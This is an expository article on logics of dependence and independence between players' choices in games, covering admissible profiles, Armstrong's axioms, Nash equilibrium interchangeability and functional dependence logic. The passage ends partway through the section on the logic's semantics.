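# The logic of dependence and independence between players' choices

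## Games as tables of possible joint choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each make a choice and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. Logicians, who study which statements follow from which others, have built formal languages for stating whether one player's choice depends on another's and for working out the consequences. Many of these languages start from a list of the joint choices that can occur.

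### Players, strategies and pay-offs

*Toward a Theory of Play* (van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy, 2011) defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of available actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for the game. When everyone moves only once, a strategy is a single action and can be called a choice. A *strategy profile*, or joint choice, consists of one strategy for every player. Each profile leads to an outcome, and a *pay-off* is a number that represents how good that outcome is for a given player. The players choose simultaneously, or at least without knowing what the others have chosen.

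The Stag Hunt is a standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) uses it as a model of the social contract. Two hunters each choose to go after a hare or a stag. Going after a hare gives a hunter a payoff of 1, whatever the other does. Going after the stag gives each hunter 2 if both do it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing.

| Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | Pay-off to 1 | Pay-off to 2 |
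|---|---|---|---|
| hare | hare | 1 | 1 |
| hare | stag | 1 | 0 |
| stag | hare | 0 | 1 |
| stag | stag | 2 | 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The Stag Hunt has two, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who switches alone drops from 2 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. In each of the two middle rows, the lone stag hunter does better by switching to hare, so neither is an equilibrium. The Stag Hunt's two equilibria are *pure*, meaning that each hunter picks one option rather than choosing at random.

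Textbooks usually print such a game as a grid, with one player's strategies down the side and the other's along the top. A table with one column per player and one row per profile contains the same information, and it works as easily for five players as for two. It also makes it easy to ask whether every combination of strategies should have a row.

### What a missing row does

In standard game theory, the set of profiles contains every combination of the players' strategies, so if one player has three strategies and the other has four, the table has twelve rows. This assumes that no player's choice restricts the options of the others, so any choices that players can make individually, they can also make together. Logicians who study agency call this principle *independence of agents*.

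The assumption sometimes fails. In *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) recall the simple case of a room with two people and one chair. Either person can sit down, but they cannot both sit at once.

In an abstract version of the same situation, Ann and Bob each choose L or R. Only the profiles LL, RL and RR can occur, where the first letter is Ann's choice.

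| Profile | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| LL | L | L |
| RL | R | L |
| RR | R | R |

Profiles that can occur are *admissible*, and LR is not one of them. Suppose Ann and Bob have one chair, which holds only one person. Ann sits if she chooses L, and Bob sits if he chooses R. Then Ann has the chair at LL, Bob has it at RR, and both stand at RL. LR cannot occur because both would be sitting in the same chair.

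If all four combinations can occur, someone who learns that Ann chose L still has two rows to consider, one for each of Bob's choices. If LR is removed, LL is the only remaining row in which Ann chooses L, so learning her choice also reveals Bob's. Van Benthem (2026) makes the general point in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that "gaps" among the possible joint values induce correlations. Van Benthem and colleagues describe the same effect from the players' side, where missing profiles may mean that one player can change a move only if another player changes too. At LL, Bob cannot switch to R on his own, because the result would be LR, so he can switch only if Ann also switches to R.

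Removing rows from a table does not always make the players' choices dependent. If we remove both LL and LR, the remaining rows are RL and RR, so Ann can only choose R but Bob can still choose either L or R. The choices are dependent when some combination never occurs even though each choice in it occurs in some row. A table with no such missing combination is a *full model*, meaning that every combination of the players' available choices is admissible.

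The three rows also contain no reason for the gap. A single chair, a promise, or a habit of Bob's could all produce them.

### Local and global dependence

Two profiles *agree* on a set of players X when every player in X makes the same choice in both. *A Simple Logic of Functional Dependence* (Baltag and van Benthem, 2021) uses this notion to define dependence on two levels. The paper's definitions use variables and values, which in a game are the players and their choices.

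Player y *locally depends* on X at an admissible profile s, written D_X y, when every admissible profile that agrees with s on X also agrees with s on y. Dependence is *global* when D_X y holds at every admissible profile. In the table, y locally depends on X at a given row if all rows with the same entries as that row in the columns of X also have the same entry for y.

For Ann and Bob there are three rows to go through.

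- At LL, no other row has Ann at L. Ann's choice therefore fixes Bob's, and D_Ann Bob is true. Bob's L also occurs in the row RL, where Ann plays R, so D_Bob Ann is false.
- At RL, Ann's R occurs with both of Bob's choices, and Bob's L occurs with both of Ann's. Neither choice fixes the other.
- At RR, Bob's R occurs in no other row, so D_Bob Ann is true. Ann's R occurs in RL too, so D_Ann Bob is false.

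The row RL is enough to rule out global dependence in either direction. So in this table, some choices determine the other player's choice, but neither player's choice always determines the other's.

Global dependence does supply such a rule. If D_X y holds everywhere, a single function gives y's choice from the choices of the players in X throughout the table. For example, if a table for the Stag Hunt lists only the two equilibrium profiles, both hare and both stag, each hunter's choice determines the other's because the two always match.

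Global dependence can also hold in only one direction. Van Benthem and Baltag's *The Modal Logic of Functional Dependence* gives a table with columns x, y and z and the rows 0 1 0, 1 1 0 and 2 0 0. Each value of x occurs in only one row, so x determines y everywhere. But y does not determine x everywhere, since y = 1 occurs with two different values of x. In the last row, x does depend locally on y, because y = 0 occurs nowhere else. A table like this needs a third option for x. With only two options for x, y could take two values and still depend on x only if each option of x gave a different value of y, and then y would also determine x.

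In D_X y, X is a set of players because several players' choices can together determine y's choice even when no single player's choice does. Suppose three people each take one of three numbered seats, which gives six admissible profiles. Knowing one person's seat leaves two possibilities for each of the others, while knowing two people's seats determines the third. X can also be empty, and D_∅ y holds when y makes the same choice in every row, as z does in van Benthem and Baltag's table.

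### Independence and what lies in between

Baltag and van Benthem show that independence requires more than the absence of dependence. Suppose two people choose from three seats and cannot take the same one. There are again six admissible profiles, and in each of them neither person's choice determines the other's, because the other person still has two seats to choose from. But the choices are not independent, because each rules out one seat for the other person.

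The players in Y are *locally independent* of the players in X, written I_X Y, when the current choices of X rule out nothing that Y can otherwise do. That is, every combination of choices that Y makes in some admissible profile also occurs in an admissible profile that agrees with the current one on X.

Local independence is not symmetric, as the row RR shows. Ann plays R in rows RL and RR, where Bob plays L and R. These are all the choices Bob makes anywhere in the table, so I_Ann Bob is true at RR. Bob plays R only in RR, where Ann plays R, but she also plays L elsewhere in the table. So I_Bob Ann is false at RR, and Bob's choice there fixes Ann's. In the chair example, if Ann stands, Bob may or may not sit, but if Bob sits, Ann must stand.

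| Profile | D_Ann Bob | D_Bob Ann | I_Ann Bob | I_Bob Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | true | false | false | true |
| RL | false | false | true | true |
| RR | false | true | true | false |

Global independence between two players, meaning independence at every row, requires every combination of their choices to appear in some row of the table. It is therefore symmetric, unlike independence at a single row. If each of Ann's choices leaves all of Bob's open, then each of Bob's choices leaves all of Ann's open.

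When I_X y fails, the current choices of X exclude at least one of y's options. Baltag and van Benthem call this a weak form of correlation. With only two options, excluding one leaves exactly one, so for Ann and Bob weak correlation and dependence coincide, and the table's D and I columns are opposites. With two people and three seats, there is weak correlation in every row but dependence in none.

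Van Benthem arranges these notions on a spectrum, with functional dependence at one end, independence at the other, and degrees of correlation in between. The spectrum is helpful, but a player who does the same thing in every row, like z in the table of numbers, is at both ends at once. Because z only ever does one thing, any player's choice fixes what z does, and no player's choice rules out anything z could otherwise do.

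These notions all describe what Baltag and van Benthem call *value dependence*, a regularity among the rows of a fixed table. *Choice dependence* concerns what information a player may use when choosing a move, for instance whether Bob can see Ann's move before making his own.

### What a logic adds

A logic turns such observations into a calculus. It begins with a *language*, which specifies which strings of symbols count as formulas. Examples are D_Ann Bob and "D_Ann Bob and not D_Bob Ann". *Truth conditions* then determine whether a formula is true at a given row of a given table. The longer formula is true at LL and false at the other two rows. A formula is *valid* when it is true at every row of every table. For example, "if X's choices fix Y's and Y's choices fix Z's, then X's choices fix Z's" is valid. "If Ann's choice fixes Bob's, then Bob's fixes Ann's" is not valid, because it is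 false at LL.

Logicians cannot check every table, since there are infinitely many, so they look for *axioms*, which are formulas accepted at the outset, and rules for deriving further formulas, called theorems. The system is *sound* when every theorem is valid and *complete* when every valid formula is a theorem. It is *decidable* when some procedure always determines, in finitely many steps, whether a formula is valid. Completeness alone does not guarantee decidability. Given a complete system, a computer can generate the theorems one after another, and every valid formula eventually appears. But if a formula has not appeared yet, there may be no way to tell whether it ever will.

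Baltag and van Benthem's logic of dependence is sound, complete and decidable, but they prove that adding independence to the language makes it undecidable. Van Benthem and colleagues note that a natural modal logic over full game matrices, where every combination of choices is possible, can also be undecidable, and that its complexity may fall drastically if some combinations can be missing.

Much of this machinery comes from outside game theory. Database theorists asked when one column of a table fixes another, and the rules that Armstrong formulated for this in 1974 are still the core of the subject. Baltag and van Benthem open with a database of six restaurants, in which price and location together fix the name although neither does so alone. A version of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there is") from the 1990s restricts the quantifiers, so that "for all" ranges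 only over the combinations of values that can occur. Modal logic, which evaluates statements at possible worlds connected by links, contributes the idea of treating each row as a world and agreement between rows as a link. Logics of agency deal with strategies, preferences and the powers of groups, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017). *Functional Dependence in Strategic Games* (2013) applies the database question to games by taking the Nash equilibria of a game as the rows, and gives a complete set of axioms for when one player's equilibrium strategy fixes another's.

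## Rules of dependence and independence in Nash equilibria

Armstrong wrote his rules for databases, but they hold for any table. If the columns are players and the rows are strategy profiles, a dependence means that some players' choices determine others', and the rules let us derive new dependences from known ones. With small changes, they also describe dependence between players' choices in the Nash equilibria of a game.

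### Armstrong's axioms

For two sets of players X and Y, X ▷ Y denotes global dependence, which means that any two rows of the table that agree on X also agree on Y. XZ is the union of X and Z, and ab ▷ c means that the choices of a and b together determine c's choice. Armstrong's system has three axioms.

- *Reflexivity*: X ▷ Y, if every player in Y is also in X.
- *Augmentation*: if X ▷ Y, we can add the same players Z to both sides and get XZ ▷ YZ.
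- *Transitivity*: X ▷ Y and Y ▷ Z together imply X ▷ Z.

All three axioms are easy to check. For augmentation, if two rows agree on X and Z, they also agree on Y because X ▷ Y, so they agree on both Y and Z. Other rules follow from the axioms. For example, adding players to the left side preserves a dependence. If X ▷ Y, then XZ ▷ Y, because reflexivity gives XZ ▷ X, and transitivity combines this with X ▷ Y.

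To find everything that a set of players fixes, given some known facts, we compute the set's *closure*. Suppose there are five players and we know that a ▷ b, bc ▷ d and d ▷ e. To find what a and c fix together, we start with {a, c} and keep adding whatever the known facts allow.

1. The set {a, c} contains a, and a ▷ b, so add b.
2. The set {a, b, c} contains b and c, and bc ▷ d, so add d.
3. The set {a, b, c, d} contains d, and d ▷ e, so add e.

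The closure of {a, c} is all five players, and each step in finding it is a short proof from the axioms. Augmenting a ▷ b with c gives ac ▷ bc, transitivity with bc ▷ d gives ac ▷ d, and transitivity with d ▷ e gives ac ▷ e. The closure of {a, d} is only {a, b, d, e}, because no known fact yields c.

A table with two rows shows that ad ▷ c does not follow, so the lack of a proof is not due to weak axioms.

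| a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows agree on the closure of {a, d} and differ everywhere else, which here is only at c. All three known facts are true in this table. The rows agree on both sides of a ▷ b and d ▷ e, and bc ▷ d holds automatically because the rows differ at c. But ad ▷ c is false, because the rows agree on a and d and differ at c. The same construction works for any list of known facts and any set X. If the left side of a known fact is inside the closure of X, its right side is too, so the rows agree on both. If part of the left side is outside, the rows differ there and the fact holds automatically. So whenever the axioms cannot prove X ▷ Y from the known facts, this construction gives a table where the facts are true and X ▷ Y is false, which is what completeness requires.

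Another way to justify these axioms is to read dependence as a kind of "if … then" between statements of constancy. X ▷ Y holds exactly when Y's choices are constant in every part of the table where X's choices are constant. *From IF to BI* (2011) uses this reading to show that Armstrong's axioms match the standard axioms for implication in intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic and does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

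### Keeping only the equilibria

Kristine Harjes and Pavel Naumov, in *Functional Dependence in Strategic Games*, apply this relation to a table whose rows are the pure Nash equilibria of a game. X ▷ Y is true in the game when any two of these equilibria that agree on X also agree on Y.

This table is empty for some games. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser could always win by turning their own coin over, so no pure profile is an equilibrium. With no rows to provide a counterexample, every claim X ▷ Y is true, even the claim that the empty set fixes both players' choices. Every claim is also true in a game with exactly one equilibrium, so a true ▷ claim is informative only when the game has at least two equilibria.

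The simplest informative case is the coordination game, in which two players each have two options and earn 1 each if they pick the same one. The equilibria are the two matching profiles, so a ▷ b and b ▷ a. If a gets a third option with the same payoffs as a₁, a ▷ b still holds but b ▷ a fails, because a₁ and the new option are both in equilibrium with the same choice by b.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
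| a₁ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| a₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| a₃ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are now (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and (a₃, b₁). Each of a's options occurs in exactly one equilibrium, so a ▷ b. But b₁ occurs with both a₁ and a₃, so b ▷ a is false.

Equilibria can show the same kind of dependence as the seating example, in which two people's seats determine the third's. In the parity game, a, b and c each choose 0 or 1, and everyone wins if the sum is even.

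| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These four profiles are the equilibria. In the other four, the sum is odd, and any player could make it even by switching. If we know two of the choices, we can work out the third, so ab ▷ c, and likewise for the other pairs. If we know only a's choice, c could still have made either choice, so a ▷ c is false.

### Games on a graph

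In a large game, a player's pay-off often depends on only a few of the others. Harjes and Naumov represent this with a graph, in which the players are points and lines join neighbours. A player's pay-off may depend only on their own choice and their neighbours' choices.

One of their examples has four players in a line, a–b–c–d, who each choose a real number. Players a and d get 0 whatever happens. Player b earns a reward for choosing the mean of a's and c's numbers, and c earns one for choosing the mean of b's and d's. In equilibrium the four numbers go up or down in equal steps, like 1, 3, 5, 7. The numbers of a and b determine the size of the step, and therefore the numbers of c and d, so ab ▷ cd. But a's number alone doesn't determine b's, so a ▷ b is false.

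The relation ab ▷ cd holds because of this game's particular pay-offs, but other facts hold in every game on the same graph. For instance, if a ▷ d, then bc ▷ d, because a and d can only affect each other through b and c. Harjes and Naumov derive this from a fourth axiom, which they call *Contiguity*.

Suppose the players are divided into two groups, U and W. The *border* of U, written ∂U, is the set of players in U who have at least one neighbour in W, and ∂W is the set of players in W who have at least one neighbour in U. Let X be a subset of U, Y a subset of W, and Z any set of players.

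- *Contiguity*: if XZ ▷ Y, then ∂U ∂W Z ▷ Y.

On the line a–b–c–d, if U contains a and b and W contains c and d, the borders are b and c. The axiom then lets us infer bc ▷ d from a ▷ d.

To prove that Contiguity holds in every game on the graph, we splice two equilibria together. Assume that XZ ▷ Y, and let s and t be equilibria that agree on ∂U, ∂W and Z. We need to show that they agree on Y.

1. Build a new profile e, in which the players in U choose as they do in s and the players in W choose as they do in t.
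2. Show that e is an equilibrium. Take any player in U. Their neighbours in U choose as in s. Any neighbours they have in W belong to ∂W, where s and t agree, so those neighbours also choose as in s. The player therefore faces the same situation as in s, and since s is an equilibrium, they cannot gain by switching. The same argument, with t in place of s, covers the players in W.
3. Compare e with s. They agree on X, which lies inside U. They agree on Z, because s and t do. Since XZ ▷ Y, they agree on Y.
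4. Compare e with t. They agree on Y, which lies inside W. So s and t agree on Y.

Step 2 uses both borders, because the players in U need the choices in ∂W to stay fixed and the players in W need the choices in ∂U to stay fixed. A set of players that cuts every path from X to Y is not always enough, as a game given by Harjes and Naumov shows. Players b and c are neighbours of each other and of both a and d, but a and d are not neighbours, so every path from a to d goes through b or c. All four players choose rock, paper or scissors, and a and d always get 0. If a and d choose the same thing, b and c also get 0. If a and d choose differently, b and c play an ordinary round of rock-paper-scissors against each other.

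When a and d differ, b and c play rock-paper-scissors, which has no pure equilibrium, so one of them wants to switch. Therefore a and d match in every equilibrium, and a ▷ d holds. When a and d match, the payoffs of b and c don't depend on their choices, so any pair of choices by them is part of an equilibrium. Their choices give no information about d's, so bc ▷ d is false. The game does not contradict Contiguity, because any division that puts a and d on different sides has a or d on the border.

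Contiguity also has a less obvious consequence for a set of players who are all at least three steps apart on the graph. If each member's choice is fixed by the choices of all the other players in the game, including the other members, then the choices of the players outside the set are enough to fix every member's choice. On the line a–b–c–d, for example, if abc ▷ d and bcd ▷ a, then bc ▷ ad. In the parity game, any two players' choices fix the third's, but all three players are neighbours, and one player's choice does not fix the other two.

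### Matching pennies as a way out

Harjes and Naumov prove that Armstrong's axioms and Contiguity are complete for the games on any given graph. For each formula that cannot be proved from these axioms, they build a game on the graph that makes the formula false. The construction resembles the two-row table, but the rows must be the equilibria of a game in which each player's pay-off depends only on their own choice and their neighbours' choices.

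A line of three players, a–b–c, is enough to show how the construction works. The axioms do not prove that if a ▷ c, then b ▷ c. To refute this implication, we need a game in which a and c always match in equilibrium and b's choice gives no information about either. This would be easy if b had infinitely many options. For example, b could receive the number b chooses whenever a and c differ, and 0 otherwise. No equilibrium would then have a and c differing, because b would always want to choose a larger number.

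Finite games need a more intricate construction. In Harjes and Naumov's, a and c can each choose 0, choose 1 or play pennies with b. Player b can pass or play pennies with both a and c, showing each of them a separate coin. Two neighbours who both choose to play pennies play Matching Pennies for a prize of 1. If one of a and c chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, b gets a penalty of 1 unless b is playing pennies.

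No equilibrium of this game involves pennies. If one player plays pennies and a neighbour does not, the neighbour can win 1 by also playing pennies and showing the right side. If both play, the loser would gain by turning a coin over. So in equilibrium b passes and a and c each choose a number. If the numbers differ, b would rather play pennies than take the penalty, so the numbers must be equal. The only equilibria are therefore 0–pass–0 and 1–pass–1, and in both a ▷ c is true and b ▷ c is false.

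The general construction begins with a complete and consistent list of ▷ claims, marked true or false, that makes the unprovable formula false. For each set X of players, it lets members of X's closure pass or play pennies, and lets everyone else choose 0, 1 or pennies. Any player who sees both a 0 and a 1 among themselves and their neighbours receives the penalty unless they play pennies. In one equilibrium everyone outside the closure chooses 0, and in another they all choose 1, so X does not determine the choice of anyone outside its closure. The proof uses Contiguity to show that every claim marked true on the list holds in this game.

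Each game handles only one left-hand side X, but a formula may combine many claims. So the players play the games for all sets X at once and add up their pay-offs. A profile is an equilibrium of the combined game when each of its parts is an equilibrium. A ▷ claim is true in the combined game exactly when it is true in every component, provided that every component has an equilibrium. If one component had none, the combined game would have none either, and every claim would be true for lack of counterexamples.

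If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the two borders together include every player, and Contiguity follows from Armstrong's axioms. Armstrong's three axioms are therefore complete by themselves for games with no restriction on the pay-offs. Considering only equilibria adds no new laws of dependence, but restricting the pay-offs with a graph does.

### Interchangeability

Nash noticed that in some games, players' choices from different equilibria can be freely combined and still form an equilibrium. Two sets of players X and Y are *interchangeable*, written X ∥ Y, if for any two equilibria s and t there is an equilibrium in which X plays as in s and Y plays as in t. This is the previous section's global independence, applied to the table of equilibria. Interchangeability matters when players have not agreed on which equilibrium to aim for. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters going for the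 stag is an equilibrium, and so is both going for hares. If one goes for the stag and the other for a hare, the result is not an equilibrium, so the two hunters are not interchangeable.

Nash showed that players in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, are interchangeable. Let v(x, y) be the amount that b pays a when a chooses x and b chooses y, and let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be equilibria. Since a cannot gain by moving from x₁ to x₂, and b cannot gain by moving from y₂ to y₁,

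v(x₁, y₁) ≥ v(x₂, y₁) ≥ v(x₂, y₂).

Exchanging the two equilibria in this argument gives

v(x₂, y₂) ≥ v(x₁, y₂) ≥ v(x₁, y₁).

So all four amounts are equal. At (x₁, y₂), a already gets v(x₂, y₂), the most a can get against y₂, and b already pays v(x₁, y₁), the least b can pay against x₁. So (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium, and so is (x₂, y₁) by the same reasoning.

Interchangeability can fail in a zero-sum game with three players. Take the coordination game and add a banker who has only one option and pays out whatever the other two win. The three pay-offs always sum to zero, but the equilibria are those of the coordination game, so a ∥ b is false. *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* shows that interchangeability can fail even when every pay-off is a sum of amounts from separate two-player games, although linear programming still finds equilibria efficiently in such games. *Strict equilibria interchangeability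 in multi-player zero-sum games* (Naumov and Simonelli, 2014) studies the multi-player case for strict equilibria, where any player who switches alone ends up worse off.

The general laws of interchangeability come from probability theory, where Dan Geiger, Azaria Paz and Judea Pearl formulated four axioms for the independence of sets of random variables. Here X, Y and Z are sets of players with no members in common.

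- *Empty set*: X ∥ ∅.
- *Symmetry*: if X ∥ Y, then Y ∥ X.
- *Monotonicity*: if X ∥ YZ, then X ∥ Y.
- *Exchange*: if X ∥ Y and XY ∥ Z, then X ∥ YZ.

Only the Exchange rule takes any work to prove. Given equilibria s and t, we want an equilibrium with X's choices from s and the choices of both Y and Z from t. Because X ∥ Y, there is an equilibrium r with X's choices from s and Y's from t. Because XY ∥ Z, there is also an equilibrium with the choices of X and Y from r and Z's from t, which is the one we want.

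The parity game shows why Exchange needs its second premise. Any two players are interchangeable, because all four combinations of their choices occur among the equilibria. But ab ∥ c is false, because 000 and 011 are equilibria, and combining a and b from 000 with c from 011 gives 001, whose sum is odd. So players can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group.

Naumov and Nicholls proved in *Game semantics for the Geiger-Paz-Pearl axioms of independence* (2011) that the four axioms are sound and complete for equilibria. In *On interchangeability of Nash equilibria in multi-player strategic games* (2013), they extended the result to strict equilibria and to mixed equilibria, where players may randomise. The axioms are also complete for probability, so independent random variables and interchangeable players obey the same laws, as far as formulas built from ∥ claims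 can express them. The axioms also govern two notions from computer science, which concern whether information leaks between parts of a system and whether concurrent processes interfere.

If the sets may overlap, X ∥ X also makes sense. It holds when the players in X make the same choices in every equilibrium, which is equivalent to ∅ ▷ X. Completeness then requires one more axiom: if X ∥ Y and Z ∥ Z, then X ∥ YZ.

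### Infinite rows of players

Both relations behave differently in *cellular games*, which Harjes and Naumov introduced as a relative of cellular automata. The players form an infinite row, and all have the same options and the same pay-off rule. Each player's pay-off depends on their own choice and those of their two immediate neighbours.

In one such game, each player chooses 0, 1 or 2, and earns 1 for matching the left-hand neighbour or choosing the next number up, where 0 comes after 2. In equilibrium, every player does one or the other. Adjacent players are not interchangeable, because everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 2 are both equilibria, but no equilibrium has a 2 directly after a 0. Players further apart are interchangeable, because two or more steps are enough to get from any number to any other.

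In a cellular game, a player can be interchangeable with everyone nearby but not with everyone far away, even though influence travels only from neighbour to neighbour. *Equilibria Interchangeability in Cellular Games* (Naumov and Protzman, 2014) proves this by constructing, for every distance n, a game in which any two different players are interchangeable unless they are exactly n places apart.

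For n = 1000, the construction carries a number along the row in 999 steps, as the sum of two parts held by adjacent players. Neither part alone reveals the number, just as no single choice in the parity game reveals another. At each step the number can stay the same or rise by one. Since the players count modulo 1001, it cannot reach one of the values by the far end. So a player's choice excludes something a thousand places away but nothing in between.

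Because any pattern of distances is possible, very few laws hold for interchangeability between single players in cellular games. Naumov and Protzman prove that three laws are enough: the relation is symmetric, it still holds if both players are shifted the same number of places along the row, and a player whose choice never varies is interchangeable with everyone.

In cellular games where each player has finitely many options, a ▷ b implies b ▷ a. This law does not hold for games in general. Shifting a whole equilibrium along the row gives another equilibrium, so the same options occur in equilibrium for a as for b. If a ▷ b, some function maps a's choice in each equilibrium to b's. This function maps the finite set of equilibrium options onto itself, so it is one-to-one, and b's choice also determines a's. The law fails in the 3-by-2 game because its players have different numbers of options.

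### Why neither relation defines the other

Naumov and Protzman note that neither dependence nor interchangeability can be expressed through the other. Four small games with two options for each player show why.

| Game | Equilibria | a ▷ b | a ∥ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | (1,1), (2,2) | true | false |
| Both earn 1, except at (1,2), where both earn 0 | (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) | false | false |
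| Both always earn 0 | all four profiles | false | true |
| Matching Pennies | none | true | true |

No formula built from ∥ claims could mean the same as a ▷ b, because the coordination game and the game with three equilibria satisfy the same ∥ claims, but only the coordination game satisfies a ▷ b. Similarly, no formula built from ▷ claims could mean the same as a ∥ b, because the game with three equilibria and the game with four satisfy the same ▷ claims, but only the game with four satisfies a ∥ b. The three equilibria form the same pattern as the admissible profiles of Ann and Bob.

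With a fixed, finite set of players, these languages have only finitely many claims and finitely many instances of the axioms, so a computer can check whether any formula is provable. When Baltag and van Benthem add independence to a much richer language, which also has modalities, the logic becomes undecidable.

### When players commit

A conditional version of interchangeability can express both dependence and independence. The relation X ∥_Z Y holds when, for any two equilibria that agree on Z, some equilibrium agrees with both on Z, with the first on X, and with the second on Y. Then X ∥_Z X means that any two equilibria that agree on Z also agree on X, which is Z ▷ X.

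Naumov and Protzman (2014), in *Conditional Interchangeability of Nash Equilibria*, argue against this definition because it keeps only the equilibria in which the players in Z make certain choices, without explaining why we should ignore the rest. They instead suppose that the players in Z publicly commit to their choices before the other players choose. X and Y are then interchangeable given Z if they are interchangeable in the remaining game, whatever choices the players in Z committed to.

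The two definitions can disagree. Suppose that a, b and c each choose a whole number and win a dollar each if all three numbers are odd or all three are even. In equilibrium the numbers are all odd or all even, since otherwise one player could switch between odd and even and everyone would win. Given b's number, a and c can therefore choose any numbers that are odd or even to match it. So a and c are interchangeable given b, according to the definition that uses equilibria of the original game.

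Now suppose b commits to the number 4. In the remaining game, a and c are in equilibrium if both choose even numbers. They are also in equilibrium if both choose odd numbers, because neither can win anything by switching alone. But they are not in equilibrium if a chooses odd and c chooses even, so a and c are no longer interchangeable. In the original game, b could complete an equilibrium with these choices by choosing an odd number, but the commitment prevents that.

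Naumov and Nicholls apply the same idea to dependence in *Rationally Functional Dependence* (2014). They contrast dependences that come from laws of nature, which obey Armstrong's axioms, with dependences that hold if everyone involved acts rationally. X *rationally determines* Y if, whatever X's players commit to, all equilibria of the remaining game agree on Y. This implies X ▷ Y, because an equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium after some players commit to their equilibrium choices. The converse fails, and rational determination is not transitive.

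In a game that Naumov and Protzman use in their completeness proof, players a, b and c each choose 0 or 1. Player a earns 1 for choosing 1. Player b earns 1 only if both a and b choose 1. Player c earns 1 for matching a. The only equilibrium has everyone choosing 1, so every ▷ claim is true in this game.

- If a commits to either number, c copies it, so a rationally determines c.
- If c commits to either number, a still chooses 1, and so does b. So c rationally determines b.
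- If a commits to 0, b earns nothing either way and may choose 0 or 1. So a does not rationally determine b.

The chain from a to c to b breaks because c's choice of 0 is a reply in the first link and a commitment in the second. When a commits to 0, c replies with 0. When c commits to 0, a is still free and chooses 1, which gives b a reason to choose 1. Adding players on the left can now also make a dependence fail. With no commitments, b must choose 1, so the empty set rationally determines b, but a does not.

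Naumov and Nicholls give four axioms that are complete for this relation. First, X rationally determines X. Second, if X rationally determines YZ, it rationally determines Y. Third, if X rationally determines Y and Z separately, it rationally determines YZ. The fourth is a weaker form of transitivity, under which X rationally determines Z if X rationally determines Y and XY rationally determines Z. In the game above, a and c together do not rationally determine b, because b is still indifferent when both commit to 0, so the weaker rule does not permit the invalid inference.

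If c is interchangeable with a and with b separately, ab ∥ c need not hold. Naumov and Protzman show that in any three-player game it does hold if c also remains interchangeable with each of them when the other commits. Take equilibria (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₂, b₂, c₂). Because a ∥ c, there is an equilibrium (a₁, x, c₂) for some x. If a commits to a₁, both (b₁, c₁) and (x, c₂) are equilibria for b and c, so by assumption (b₁, c₂) is too. Neither b nor c can therefore gain by switching at (a₁, b₁, c₂). The same argument with b committing to b₁ shows that a cannot gain either, so (a₁, b₁, c₂) is an equilibrium. In the parity game, a and c stop being interchangeable as soon as b commits. Naumov and Protzman also give axioms for conditional interchangeability that are complete when a single player commits, but they left the case of larger groups open.

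### Predicting a choice and influencing it

If X ▷ Y holds, an observer who knows the game and knows that the players have reached an equilibrium can infer Y's choices from X's. In the Stag Hunt, if this observer sees one hunter go after the stag, they can conclude that the other has too. But the hunters choose without seeing each other, so one hunter's switch from stag to hare does not make the other switch. The resulting profile is not an equilibrium, so ▷ does not apply to it.

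Naumov and Protzman object that nothing justifies keeping only some of the equilibria. Their objection is therefore fair if ▷ is supposed to describe influence, but much weaker if it is supposed to describe prediction. Someone who learns b's choice, without b having announced it to the other players, has good reason to set aside the equilibria in which b chose something else.

A more serious limitation is that whether a formula is true depends only on the set of equilibria. The Stag Hunt and the coordination game have matching sets, so they satisfy the same ▷ and ∥ claims. Yet a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 for certain, while a player in the coordination game has no safe option. This difference affects which equilibrium the players are likely to reach, and whether they reach one.

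Rational determination is closer to influence because it concerns how others respond to a commitment, but it requires only that the response be unique, not that it vary with the commitment. In the game with a, b and c, player c copies whatever a commits to, while b chooses 1 whatever c commits to. Both cases count as rational determination. The empty set also rationally determines both b and c, so checking what happens without any commitment does not distinguish the two cases. The relation ▷ does not distinguish them either, because the game has only one equilibrium and every ▷ claim is therefore true in it.

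## The modal logic of functional dependence

The *logic of functional dependence*, or LFD, can express what a player chooses, and that a dependence holds in one row of a table but fails in another. A ▷ claim can express neither, because it describes the whole table at once. Baltag and van Benthem built LFD by adding the local dependence atoms D_X y to a logic in which "for all" ranges only over the admissible profiles.

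### Formulas and when they are true

LFD is about variables and their values, which in a game are the players and their choices. A model consists of a table with at least one row and some *predicates*, which name properties of choices or relations between them. For Ann and Bob, let L and R be predicates for the two options, so that L(Ann) is true in the rows where Ann chooses L. A predicate can also relate several players' choices. For example, it can hold when two chosen numbers have an even sum.

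The grammar of LFD fits on one line:

φ ::= P(x₁, …, xₙ) | D_X y | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | 𝔻_X φ

So a formula is either an atom, which applies a predicate to players or states a dependence, or a combination of smaller formulas. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", and we can define "or" and "if … then" (written →) from these two. At a row s:

- P(x₁, …, xₙ) is true when the predicate P holds of the choices that x₁, …, xₙ make in s.
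- D_X y is true when every row that agrees with s on X also agrees with s on y.
- ¬φ is true when φ is false at s.
- φ ∧ ψ is true when φ and ψ are both true at s.
- 𝔻_X φ is true when φ is true at every row that agrees with s on X.

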